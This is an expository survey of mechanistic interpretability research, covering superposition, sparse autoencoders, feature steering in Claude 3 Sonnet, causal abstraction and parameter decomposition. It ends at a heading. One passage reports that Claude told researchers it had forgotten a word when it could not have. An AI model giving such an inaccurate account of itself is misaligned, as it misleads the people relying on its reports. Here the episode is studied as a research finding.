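A list of human concepts contains only those people thought to include, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) consider a limitation in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* because models and people often solve the same problem in different ways. Image classifiers tend to recognize elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic used for clock times, used a Fourier transform, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

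Researchers who guess the wrong concepts can also miss the ones a network uses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features like "there is a black piece here", but the network represented each piece as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent.

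The alternative is to split the network into parts first and then work out what each part does. Many neurons, the obvious parts to use, respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Naming this neuron in an explanation wouldn't show which of the four had mattered.

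### More features than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis treats features as directions rather than as individual neurons. It describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from the vectors that models use for words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* adds a practical reason to expect features to be directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, so it can read a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

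Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak one that covers only some concepts. They find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that span several dimensions.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. For two random directions, the chance that the overlap exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(−nε²/2). Since N directions form about N²/2 pairs, their overlaps can all stay within ε if N is below exp(nε²/4). With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that allows exp(25), or about 72 billion, directions.

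According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this extra room to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because each active feature slightly changes the readings of the features it overlaps with.

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether networks would accept this cost. The input was a list of five made-up features, x₁ to x₅. Each was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the five numbers into two, h = Wx, and then tried to recover them:

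x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction for feature i. Training minimized the squared errors, weighted so that some features mattered more than others. The outcome depended on how rare the features were:

- When the features were never zero, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions, and the network dropped the other three.
- When each was zero 80 percent of the time, the network stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions.
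- At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while non-neighboring directions overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias b of −0.31 and the cutoff at zero remove everything except feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, their sum points exactly along feature 2. The network then outputs 0.31 for feature 2, although it is absent, and 0 for features 1 and 3. Such collisions are rare when the features themselves are rare. A network without the cutoff at zero never used superposition, however rare the features were.

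Masip and colleagues measure this crowding with a feature's allocated capacity. For directions of length 1, the capacity is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with every direction, including its own. Each pentagon feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4, so the five features share the two dimensions equally.

In this experiment, the features were known in advance. For real networks, *Toy Models of Superposition* considers the three definitions mentioned at the start. Counting every function of the input as a feature would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover before chemists did. The paper adopts the third definition, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron,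 though it acknowledges that this is slightly circular. The definition fits superposition well because a network that stores features in superposition behaves like a noisy copy of a larger network in which each feature has its own neuron.

Neurons with several meanings aren't proof of superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron turns on for just one context, the network predicts that word perfectly and guesses among the other three, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two contexts, the average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

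### Learning the dictionary

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, it may be possible to recover the list from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation a into a strength for each feature,

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ),

and the decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation from a dictionary of directions dᵢ:

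â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... .

Training adjusts w, b, c and d over many activations to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term, the reconstruction error, isn't enough by itself, because with more directions than dimensions there are usually infinitely many ways to rebuild the same activation. The second term favors solutions in which most strengths are zero. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The directions also need a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, without making anything sparser.

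The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If an activation consists of one feature with strength s, and the autoencoder estimates that strength as f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths, with k usually between 32 and 150. Batch TopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so complicated inputs can use more features than simple ones. JumpReLU autoencoders instead learn a separate threshold for each feature and set any strength below it to zero.

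*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains why sparsity might lead to the network's own features. Superposition helps a network only if its features are rarely active, so activations that store features this way should be sparse sums of them. Bricken and colleagues argue for using such a simple encoder. Finding the best sparse sum exactly is computationally very hard, and a method more powerful than the encoder, which is about as powerful as one layer of the network, might extract features that the network itself can't access.

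In the three-pixel example, the hidden layer has only three activations: (1, 0) when pixels 1 and 2 are both black, (0, 1) when both are white, and (0, 0) otherwise. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds each activation exactly, using at most one direction. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 can therefore find the features "both black" and "both white".

The answer lies along (1, 1), the direction that the labels "alike" produced. The dictionary has no entry for this direction, because the best reconstruction of (1, 0) using (1, 1) alone is (½, ½), and the training objective doesn't depend on the network's output. For the image 110, the dictionary therefore gives the explanation "both black", as the best anchor does. This describes how the network works more accurately than "pixels 1 and 2 are equal", because the network detects the two cases separately. In the second network,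 the same method would find "only pixel 1 is black" and "only pixel 2 is black".

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 percent of the training text. No single neuron did the same, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When Bricken and colleagues gave the model a list of the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its maximum, the text it produced changed to match the feature.

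To check that such features didn't just reflect patterns in the text, they shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the result. Many of its features each responded to a single token, and they couldn't make much sense of the others.

To measure how much the dictionary missed, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. This did 21 percent as much damage to the model's predictions as deleting the layer. With 131,072 features, the figure fell to 5.5 percent. They warn against reading too much into these numbers, because the remaining damage may come from a very large number of rare features.

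Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet the following year, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

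Many of the features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Another feature responded to mistakes in computer code, including a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and a division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

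The dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. A combination of features can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

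### Where a feature begins

Like any direction, a dictionary feature needs a threshold before it picks out a set of inputs. The encoder sets one at zero, which is not always a good choice. Of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active at all, 81 percent were in Arabic script. The share was 25 percent where the feature was barely active and 98 percent where its strength was above 5. A higher threshold makes the name "Arabic" more accurate but leaves out more inputs.

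Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the inputs that activate the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature have nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues' own examples of weak activations include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

They suggest several explanations for weak activations. The model might be less certain that the concept is present, or the input might be only loosely related to it. The activation might also be interference from an overlapping direction, like the 0.31 activation of a pentagon feature when only its neighbor is active. Or the autoencoder may have learned a slightly wrong direction, or the researchers may have chosen a slightly wrong name. Discarding weak activations makes the feature cleaner if they are interference, but loses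 information if they express uncertainty.

Templeton and colleagues report that rounding weak activations down to zero can make features more specific without much increase in reconstruction error, which suggests that many weak activations carry little information. Strong activations also have more effect on the output. In a one-layer model, this is because a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is nearly proportional to how strongly it activates. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive argument.

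### Naming a direction and testing the name

Nobody can inspect 12 million features by hand, so language models describe most of them. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts, and the description scores well if the predictions match the actual responses. A model can also use descriptions to predict a feature's effects. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues had a language model judge from the description alone whether a feature or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

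Such tests can show whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but it is harder to check whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. For example, the Arabic feature did not activate on the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active instead. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure this for abstract concepts, because it is difficult to collect an unbiased sample of texts about them.

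A good description still doesn't show that the model uses the feature. For that, researchers change the feature's strength and watch the output. Barez and colleagues list three things to test:

- Necessity: does removing the feature remove the behavior?
- Sufficiency: does activating only the feature produce the behavior?
- Specificity: do its effects match the concept and nothing else?

In the three-pixel network, setting "both black" to 0 for the image 110 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the feature is necessary for that answer. Setting it to 1 for the image 100 changes the output from 0 to 1, so it is also sufficient there. For the image 000, however, the same change gives the activation (1, 1) and an output of 2. No image can produce these values, so interventions can put a network into states that it never reaches by itself.

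Some of Claude 3 Sonnet's features passed tests of this kind. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature to three times its maximum activation, the model reported an error in correct code. When they made the feature strongly negative, the model predicted what faulty code would have printed without the mistake. With an addition feature at five times its maximum, the model treated a function that multiplied 1 by 2 as addition and answered 3. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. The bridge result is the weakest evidence about ordinary behavior, because no normal text activates the feature nearly that strongly.

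Measuring the effect of removing each feature takes a separate run of the model, so researchers often estimate the effects first. The estimate is the feature's strength multiplied by how fast the output changes along its direction, fᵢ(∇h · dᵢ). The part in brackets is the same sensitivity that Kim and colleagues calculate for their concept directions. In Templeton and colleagues' case studies, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects of removing the features.

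These effects are often more informative than activation strengths. One prompt quoted someone who wanted to be alone and left the model to fill in how he felt. The features that did most to make it answer "sad" rather than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Some of the most strongly active features responded only to the words "be" and "alone".

Searching a dictionary can also reveal features that nobody would have thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it said it had, which was impossible. A feature for inner conflict was among those active just before the reply. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

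They also compared dictionary features with directions calculated by subtracting the activations for a few negative examples from those for a few positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most didn't change the model's behavior as intended. This doesn't show that dictionaries beat labeled concepts in general, because Kim and colleagues typically had dozens of images for each concept. A dictionary's clearest advantage is that researchers train it once and can then search it for any concept.

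### From activations to computations

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder has the same two parts and the same kind of penalty, but it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. Barez and colleagues report that transcoders perform at least as well as autoencoders for this purpose.

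A transcoder may produce the right outputs by a different method from the network it stands in for. Suppose it reads the three pixels and predicts the first network's answer. It could learn that network's hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and add them, or it could learn the second network's units and subtract them from 1. Both versions reproduce all eight answers, and each of their features is active on a quarter of the images, so they have the same loss.

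In a deep network, a feature may also persist through many layers, and separate transcoders would have to find it again at each layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. If zⱼ is the strength of feature j and vⱼ(m) is the direction it adds at layer m, the prediction for layer m is the sum of zⱼvⱼ(m) over all features that read from layer m or earlier. Researchers can use these features to draw a graph of how features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

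Researchers test a cross-layer transcoder by replacing all the network's layers of neurons with it. In a 2025 experiment on an 18-layer language model, this "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original for only about half of the prompts. To study a single prompt, researchers copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and add a correction at each layer for what the features missed. These corrections guarantee that the replacement matches the original exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. Because the attention patterns are copied, the analysis also doesn't explain how the model computed them.

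The computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. A 40-layer model needs 40 encoders and 820 decoders. Barez and colleagues estimate that the method takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, for a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They note that few studies have used it so far.

Simpler dictionaries have become much easier to get. Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, provides them for Google's Gemma 3 models, including some with more than 10 billion parameters. Crosscoders, another variant, learn one set of features for several layers or several models. In 2026, Masip and colleagues used crosscoders to follow features inside a vision transformer as it learned new groups of images and forgot old ones. But dictionaries that reconstruct activations better haven't reliably been more useful in practice, and two training runs on the same activations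 can produce quite different features.

Some researchers now change the model to suit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2025 that trains a language model further while constraining its activations to be sparse sums of a fixed dictionary's directions. The model keeps most of its abilities. A 2026 version trains the model and the dictionary together and pushes the directions to be perpendicular, so that each activation has only one description in terms of the dictionary. That description applies to the retrained model, and the original may have worked differently.

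## Features as variables in the model's computation

Some researchers define a feature as a variable that the network itself uses to compute its answer. They do this because a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs by a method that the layer doesn't use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares such features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to propose both before they can look for them. A feature in this sense doesn't have to be a direction or have a human name.

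The argument for this definition is that an explanation should still hold on unfamiliar inputs and after someone edits the model. An explanation that matches the model's answers on every familiar input may fail in both cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match in outputs behavioral faithfulness. They want explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer.

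For the three-pixel classifier, "pixels 1 and 2 are equal" and "both are black, or both are white" give the same answer for all eight images but different answers for gray pixels, since two pixels with the value 0.5 are equal but neither black nor white. As the gray fill-ins showed, the two networks also give different answers for gray. The adding network, whose units h₁ and h₂ use the sum of the pixels, fits "both black, or both white", and the subtracting network, whose units use their difference, fits "equal". Each explanation works outside the data only for the network that computes in a similar way.

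### Testing a variable by swapping its value

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a way to test whether a network carries out a program that people can read. Besides the program, a researcher needs a map from the network to the program's variables. The map assigns each variable its own group of neurons and translates the group's activations into values of the variable. It can leave some neurons out. The test, called an interchange intervention, has four steps:

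1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of one group.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but overwrite that group with the recorded activations.
3. Make the same swap in the program, by giving the variable the value it has for the source.
4. Check whether the network and the program give the same answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the program and the network agree. If the source and the base are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the test only checks whether the program gives the network's usual answers.

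We can map the single variable of a program, "equal?", to the whole hidden layer of the adding network. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean "yes", and (0, 0) means "no". With 100 as the base and 110 as the source, the hidden layer becomes (1, 0) and the network outputs 1, as the program does. The network and the program agree for all 64 pairs of images. The subtracting network also matches the program, but its activations translate to "yes" and "no" differently.

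Another program has two variables, "both black" and "both white", and answers 1 if either is true. In the adding network, they map to h₁ and h₂. Swapping only h₁, with 000 as the base and 110 as the source, makes both variables true and gives an output of 2, which no image produces. The program passes every test if any output of at least ½ counts as the answer 1. If the output must be exactly 0 or 1, the program fails 4 of the 64 swaps of h₁. No map makes this program fit the subtracting network, because 110 and 000 produce the same hidden activation there.

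Both programs therefore describe the adding network correctly, but "equal?" is the coarser description. Geiger and colleagues show that every map of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. Here, merging h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and then merging its values (1, 0) and (0, 1), leaves only "equal?".

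A coarser description can be the better explanation. Geiger and colleagues repeat a philosopher's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. Similarly, it would be misleading to say that the adding network answers 1 for 110 because both pixels are black, since two white pixels would have had the same effect. But someone who wants to edit the network needs the finer description. Deleting h₁ makes the network wrong about 110 and 111 without changing its other answers, and a program with only "equal?" can't express this effect.

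In trained networks, a variable is often spread over neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious program checks each pair and then compares the results. They built one network by hand to work this way, and it agreed with the program on every swap. The weights of a network trained on the task did not show whether it used the program. But a learned rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates made the program fit, with each variable on its own set of new axes. The map must be limited, for example to rotations, because unrestricted maps make the test trivial.

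### Variables arranged in a circle

A variable can need more than one axis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that gives each input in some set a list of numbers. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if shifting and rotating its axes can split it in either of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
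- The parts are never active together, like separate indicators for different breeds of dog.

Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Points on a circle are an example, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position, however we rotate the axes.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder should learn many similar directions around a circle, so they grouped similar dictionary directions together. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order. In Mistral 7B, a larger language model, they found circles for days and months.

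To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and Llama 3 solved 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

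The experiment shows that Mistral and Llama read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add days by moving around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites another 2026 study that found Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. The prediction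 changed by one to two hours when the activation was moved the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times.

Other tests suggested seven separate states. When the researchers moved an early layer's activation around the circle at a steady speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, its activation moved toward the center of the circle, not along the edge between them. Weekdays in ordinary web text formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

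The variable is therefore better described as a choice among seven values that happen to lie in a circle than as an angle. But days of the week are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether variables such as color behave differently. Researchers have reported many other shapes, including a helix for numbers.

### From memorized inputs to primitives

Even a layer we understand completely can have several reasonable lists of features. Suppose a model sorts pictures into red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. One layer represents color on one axis and shape on another, and the next layer uses both to choose the answer. We could say the first layer has two features, color and shape, or four, one for each kind of object. If we had tested the model on only twenty pictures, we could list twenty features, one per picture, and still explain every answer correctly.

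These lists fall on a spectrum. At one end, each feature is a memorized input. In the middle, features divide the inputs into cases that the model treats alike. At the other end, features are computational primitives, the basic variables of the network's algorithm. Similarly, someone reconstructing a program's source code from the finished software could record its output for every input, describe what it does in each kind of situation, or recover the original variables.

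A sparse autoencoder may learn features for combinations of properties, such as "red cube", instead of the separate properties that the model uses. Suppose red is +1 and blue is −1 on the color axis, and cube is +1 and egg is −1 on the shape axis. A dictionary with the directions "red", "blue", "cube" and "egg" needs two active features for every object, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with one diagonal direction for each of the four kinds of object needs only one active feature, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the second has the lower sparsity penalty, even though the next layer reads color and shape separately. A much larger dictionary might have a separate feature for each picture.

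Primitives are hard to identify even in tiny networks. The network trained on modular addition represents its two numbers by sines and cosines, and one of its layers has to combine them. Researchers first concluded that this layer multiplies them, after checking every possible input, but didn't explain how its neurons could do so. A later hypothesis was that the neurons approximate two squares and subtract them, using the identity

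xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

Further work found that the neurons instead approximate an integral of trigonometric functions, and this integral equals the right answer. Almost all confirmed primitives have come from toy networks like this one, trained on tasks with a known algorithm.

Features that only divide inputs into cases are useful if the model behaves similarly within each case. Some researchers have concluded that such features are of little use, because an explanation built on them may generalize differently from the network. The gray pixels show that this can happen. But software testers routinely divide inputs into groups that a program should treat alike and test a few from each, and mathematicians prove theorems case by case. A safety test of the object classifier could likewise check four cases instead of every picture.

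How far along the spectrum to look also depends on the model. The adding network computes "both black" and "both white" as variables, but in the subtracting network they are only a way of grouping images. Memorized features can also be the right ones. A language model has no rule for working out celebrities' birthdays, so the best account of how it produces them may be a list.

### When one dictionary isn't enough

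A network may use both specific cases and more basic variables. For example, a language model might represent a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Each animal would be a combination of these attributes. Some later parts of the model might read the direction for "elephant" to look up facts about elephants, while others read the direction for "size", which the model also uses for houses and economies. Both the animals and the attributes would then be variables in the computation, each with its own direction.

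No dictionary can include all 1,050 features at the strengths the model uses, because the activation for an elephant equals both "elephant" at full strength and the sum of the elephant's attributes. Adding the two gives twice the activation. Halving all the strengths corrects the total, but then none of them matches the value that later parts of the model use.

The same thing would happen if the adding network were part of a larger model in which one part read "both black" and another read "equal". For the image 110, the direction for "both black" already rebuilds the whole hidden activation, (1, 0). Adding the (½, ½) from the direction for "equal" gives (1½, ½).

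A diagram that uses only one of the two lists makes part of the model hard to follow. If it uses only animals, a part that reads "size" has up to a thousand small connections, and if it uses only attributes, each fact about elephants has fifty connections. Training doesn't force different parts of a model to use the same list, so this problem could be common, but nobody has measured how common it is.

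If some part of the model responds specifically to the combination of attributes that represents an elephant, an explanation that mentions only the attributes will miss what that part does. The model can't represent an elephant without those attributes, but that doesn't make them the only real features. Every feature in a network is also a combination of neurons, and that doesn't make neurons the best units for explaining the network. A possible way to identify the features is to find the separate computations first and then see which directions each one reads.

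### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition does this by dividing up the network's parameters, mostly the weights by which each layer multiplies its inputs. Researchers had already split weight matrices into factors, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first version of the method, notes that those factors were not minimal or simple. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements for the components:

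- Faithfulness: they add up to the network's original parameters.
- Minimality: the network uses as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each involves as little of the network's machinery as possible.

The first version uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for an input, runs the network with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. The stochastic version removes supposedly unused components at random, fully or partly, and trains the rest to keep the output the same.

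*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of this random removal with an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces uvᵀ, each of which measures the incoming activation along the direction v and writes the result along u. A second network learns to predict how much each piece matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing any fraction of a piece that scores 0, in any combination with other unneeded pieces, should not change the output.

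In the adding network, a single piece can supply all the weights between the pixels and the hidden layer. It reads x₁ + x₂, the number of black pixels among the first two, and writes this number to h₁ with a plus sign and to h₂ with a minus sign. The weights suggest a third account of the network, in which it counts black pixels and outputs 1 if the count is 0 or 2. In the subtracting network, the corresponding piece reads x₁ − x₂.

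This example also shows why partial removal matters. If we delete the piece while the network processes 110, but leave the constants in h₁ and h₂ alone, the network responds as it would to two white pixels and still outputs 1. If we tested only complete removal, we would conclude that the output for this image doesn't depend on the piece. But removing half of the piece changes the count from 2 to 1, and the output falls to 0.

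Bushnaq and colleagues' strict test also excludes decompositions at the memorized end of the spectrum. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for every training input, each built to give the right output for that input alone, plus one more that makes the total equal the original weights. Running only the component marked as needed would reproduce every answer, but we would learn nothing from the components about how the network works. This decomposition fails the test because the other components would ruin the output if the adversary left some of them in place.

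Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, and the model used about 10,000 of them, averaging 205 per token. To check that the method wasn't splitting computations into ever narrower cases, they repeated it with between half and four times as many pieces available. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas in transcoders it grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

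Many pieces had recognizable roles. In one attention layer, a piece that responded to forms of "to be" interacted with another that responded to words like "there" and "it", and together they detected phrases such as "there is". Researchers usually study the units of an attention layer, called heads, separately, but most of these pieces were spread across multiple heads.

The researchers also edited by hand a piece of the model that responds to the first character of an emoticon. They changed its output direction so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, but it shows that they understood the piece well enough to predict the effect of changing it.

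The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the needed pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million features did about as well by this measure on GPT-4, but it replaced only one layer, and comparisons between such different models are rough. The adversary also changed the model's predictions moderately when given 20 steps to search for a harmful combination of removals, and drastically when given 320.

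For the prompt "< u , v", Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that were enough to predict the closing bracket with everything else removed. When an adversary chose how much of the other pieces to leave in, those 14 completely failed to predict it. Requiring an explanation to resist every such choice may be too strict, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects from parts of the network that play almost no role. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough.

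They also concede that they haven't yet explained the model's computation. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a given input, but nobody could calculate the model's answer from a diagram. Researchers would also need to describe what happens when several pieces feed into the same neuron and the neuron cuts off or bends their sum. In the adding network, this step turns a count of black pixels into "both black" and "both white".

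## What can be proved by analysing the model, and at what cost

The anchors algorithm relies on samples, so it can only estimate how often a feature goes with an answer. A proof from the classifier could rule out exceptions that the samples missed. The simplest claim to prove is that some positions of the input fix the model's answer, whatever the other positions contain. In the three-pixel image 110, pixels 1 and 2 fix the answer. Logicians call such a set an implicant, and a prime implicant if it no longer fixes the answer when we drop any one position.

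A prime implicant isn't always the smallest implicant. Suppose a different classifier answers 1 if pixel 3 is black or if pixels 1 and 2 are both black. For the image 111, {3} and {1, 2} are both prime implicants. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, note that a classifier with d inputs can have one prime implicant of size 1 and another of size d − 1.

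Allowing no exceptions can also make an explanation very long. In some classifiers, one position fixes the answer with 99 percent probability, but only the entire input fixes it always. A looser requirement is that a set S of positions has a precision of at least δ:

P(f(y) = f(x), given that y matches x on S) ≥ δ.

We call such a set δ-sufficient. A set is δ-sufficient exactly when its distortion, the measure Macdonald and colleagues use to choose masks, is at most (1 − δ)/2. For the image 110, the empty set is δ-sufficient for δ up to 1/2. For any higher δ, the set must include both pixel 1 and pixel 2.

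### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied how hard it is to decide whether an input has a δ-sufficient set of at most k positions. Their inputs are lists of d bits, and their classifiers are circuits of AND, OR and NOT, which neural networks can imitate. They proved that for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1 the problem is complete for the class NP^PP, so it is as hard as any problem in that class.

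The problem combines a search with a count. There are 2^d sets to choose from, and for each one we have to check whether enough of the possible completions get the same answer. There can be exponentially many completions.

Sampling avoids the counting if we accept a margin of error γ. Trying 2 ln 3/γ² random completions (220 for γ = 0.1) is enough to tell a set with a precision of at least δ from one with a precision below δ − γ. The test is right at least two times in three, and more samples make it more reliable.

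The search remains hard even with this margin. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set to within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α above 0. Returning the entire input achieves a factor of d, so in the worst case no efficient algorithm does much better.

The proof builds a classifier around a logical formula. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes it true is a standard NP-complete problem. The classifier's input has a group of bits for each variable, plus a long row of extra bits. A variable counts as true only if all the bits in its group are 1. The classifier answers 1 if the formula is true or if every extra bit is 1. The input to explain consists entirely of 1s.

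If some choice of values makes the formula true, fixing the groups of the variables it sets to true is enough. The other bits are random, so every other group almost certainly contains a 0, which makes its variable false. If no choice makes the formula true, only the extra row can produce the answer 1, so a sufficient set must include nearly all of it. The row can be much longer than all the groups together, which makes the smallest sufficient set much larger in this case. An algorithm that could roughly estimate the size of the smallest sufficient set could therefore determine whether the formula can be true.

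Nobody would train a classifier like this, and Wäldchen and colleagues stress that theirs is a worst-case result. People regularly solve optimization problems that are NP-hard in general. In their later paper on Merlin-Arthur classifiers, they add that the hardness result applies to networks of two or more layers, while efficient algorithms find prime implicants for decision trees and monotonic functions.

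Decision trees are still easier when exceptions are allowed, but fixing another position can then lower the precision. Suppose a classifier answers 1 if pixel 1 or pixel 2 is black, and we explain its answer for an image where only pixel 2 is black. With nothing fixed, the precision is 3/4. Fixing pixel 1 as white lowers it to 1/2. A set may therefore contain a smaller sufficient set that we can't reach by dropping one position at a time. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) proves that, for decision trees and several other kinds of classifier, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a sufficient set from which no single position can be dropped. To guarantee that no smaller set inside it is sufficient, the algorithm also needs an oracle for NP problems.

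### A way around the theorem

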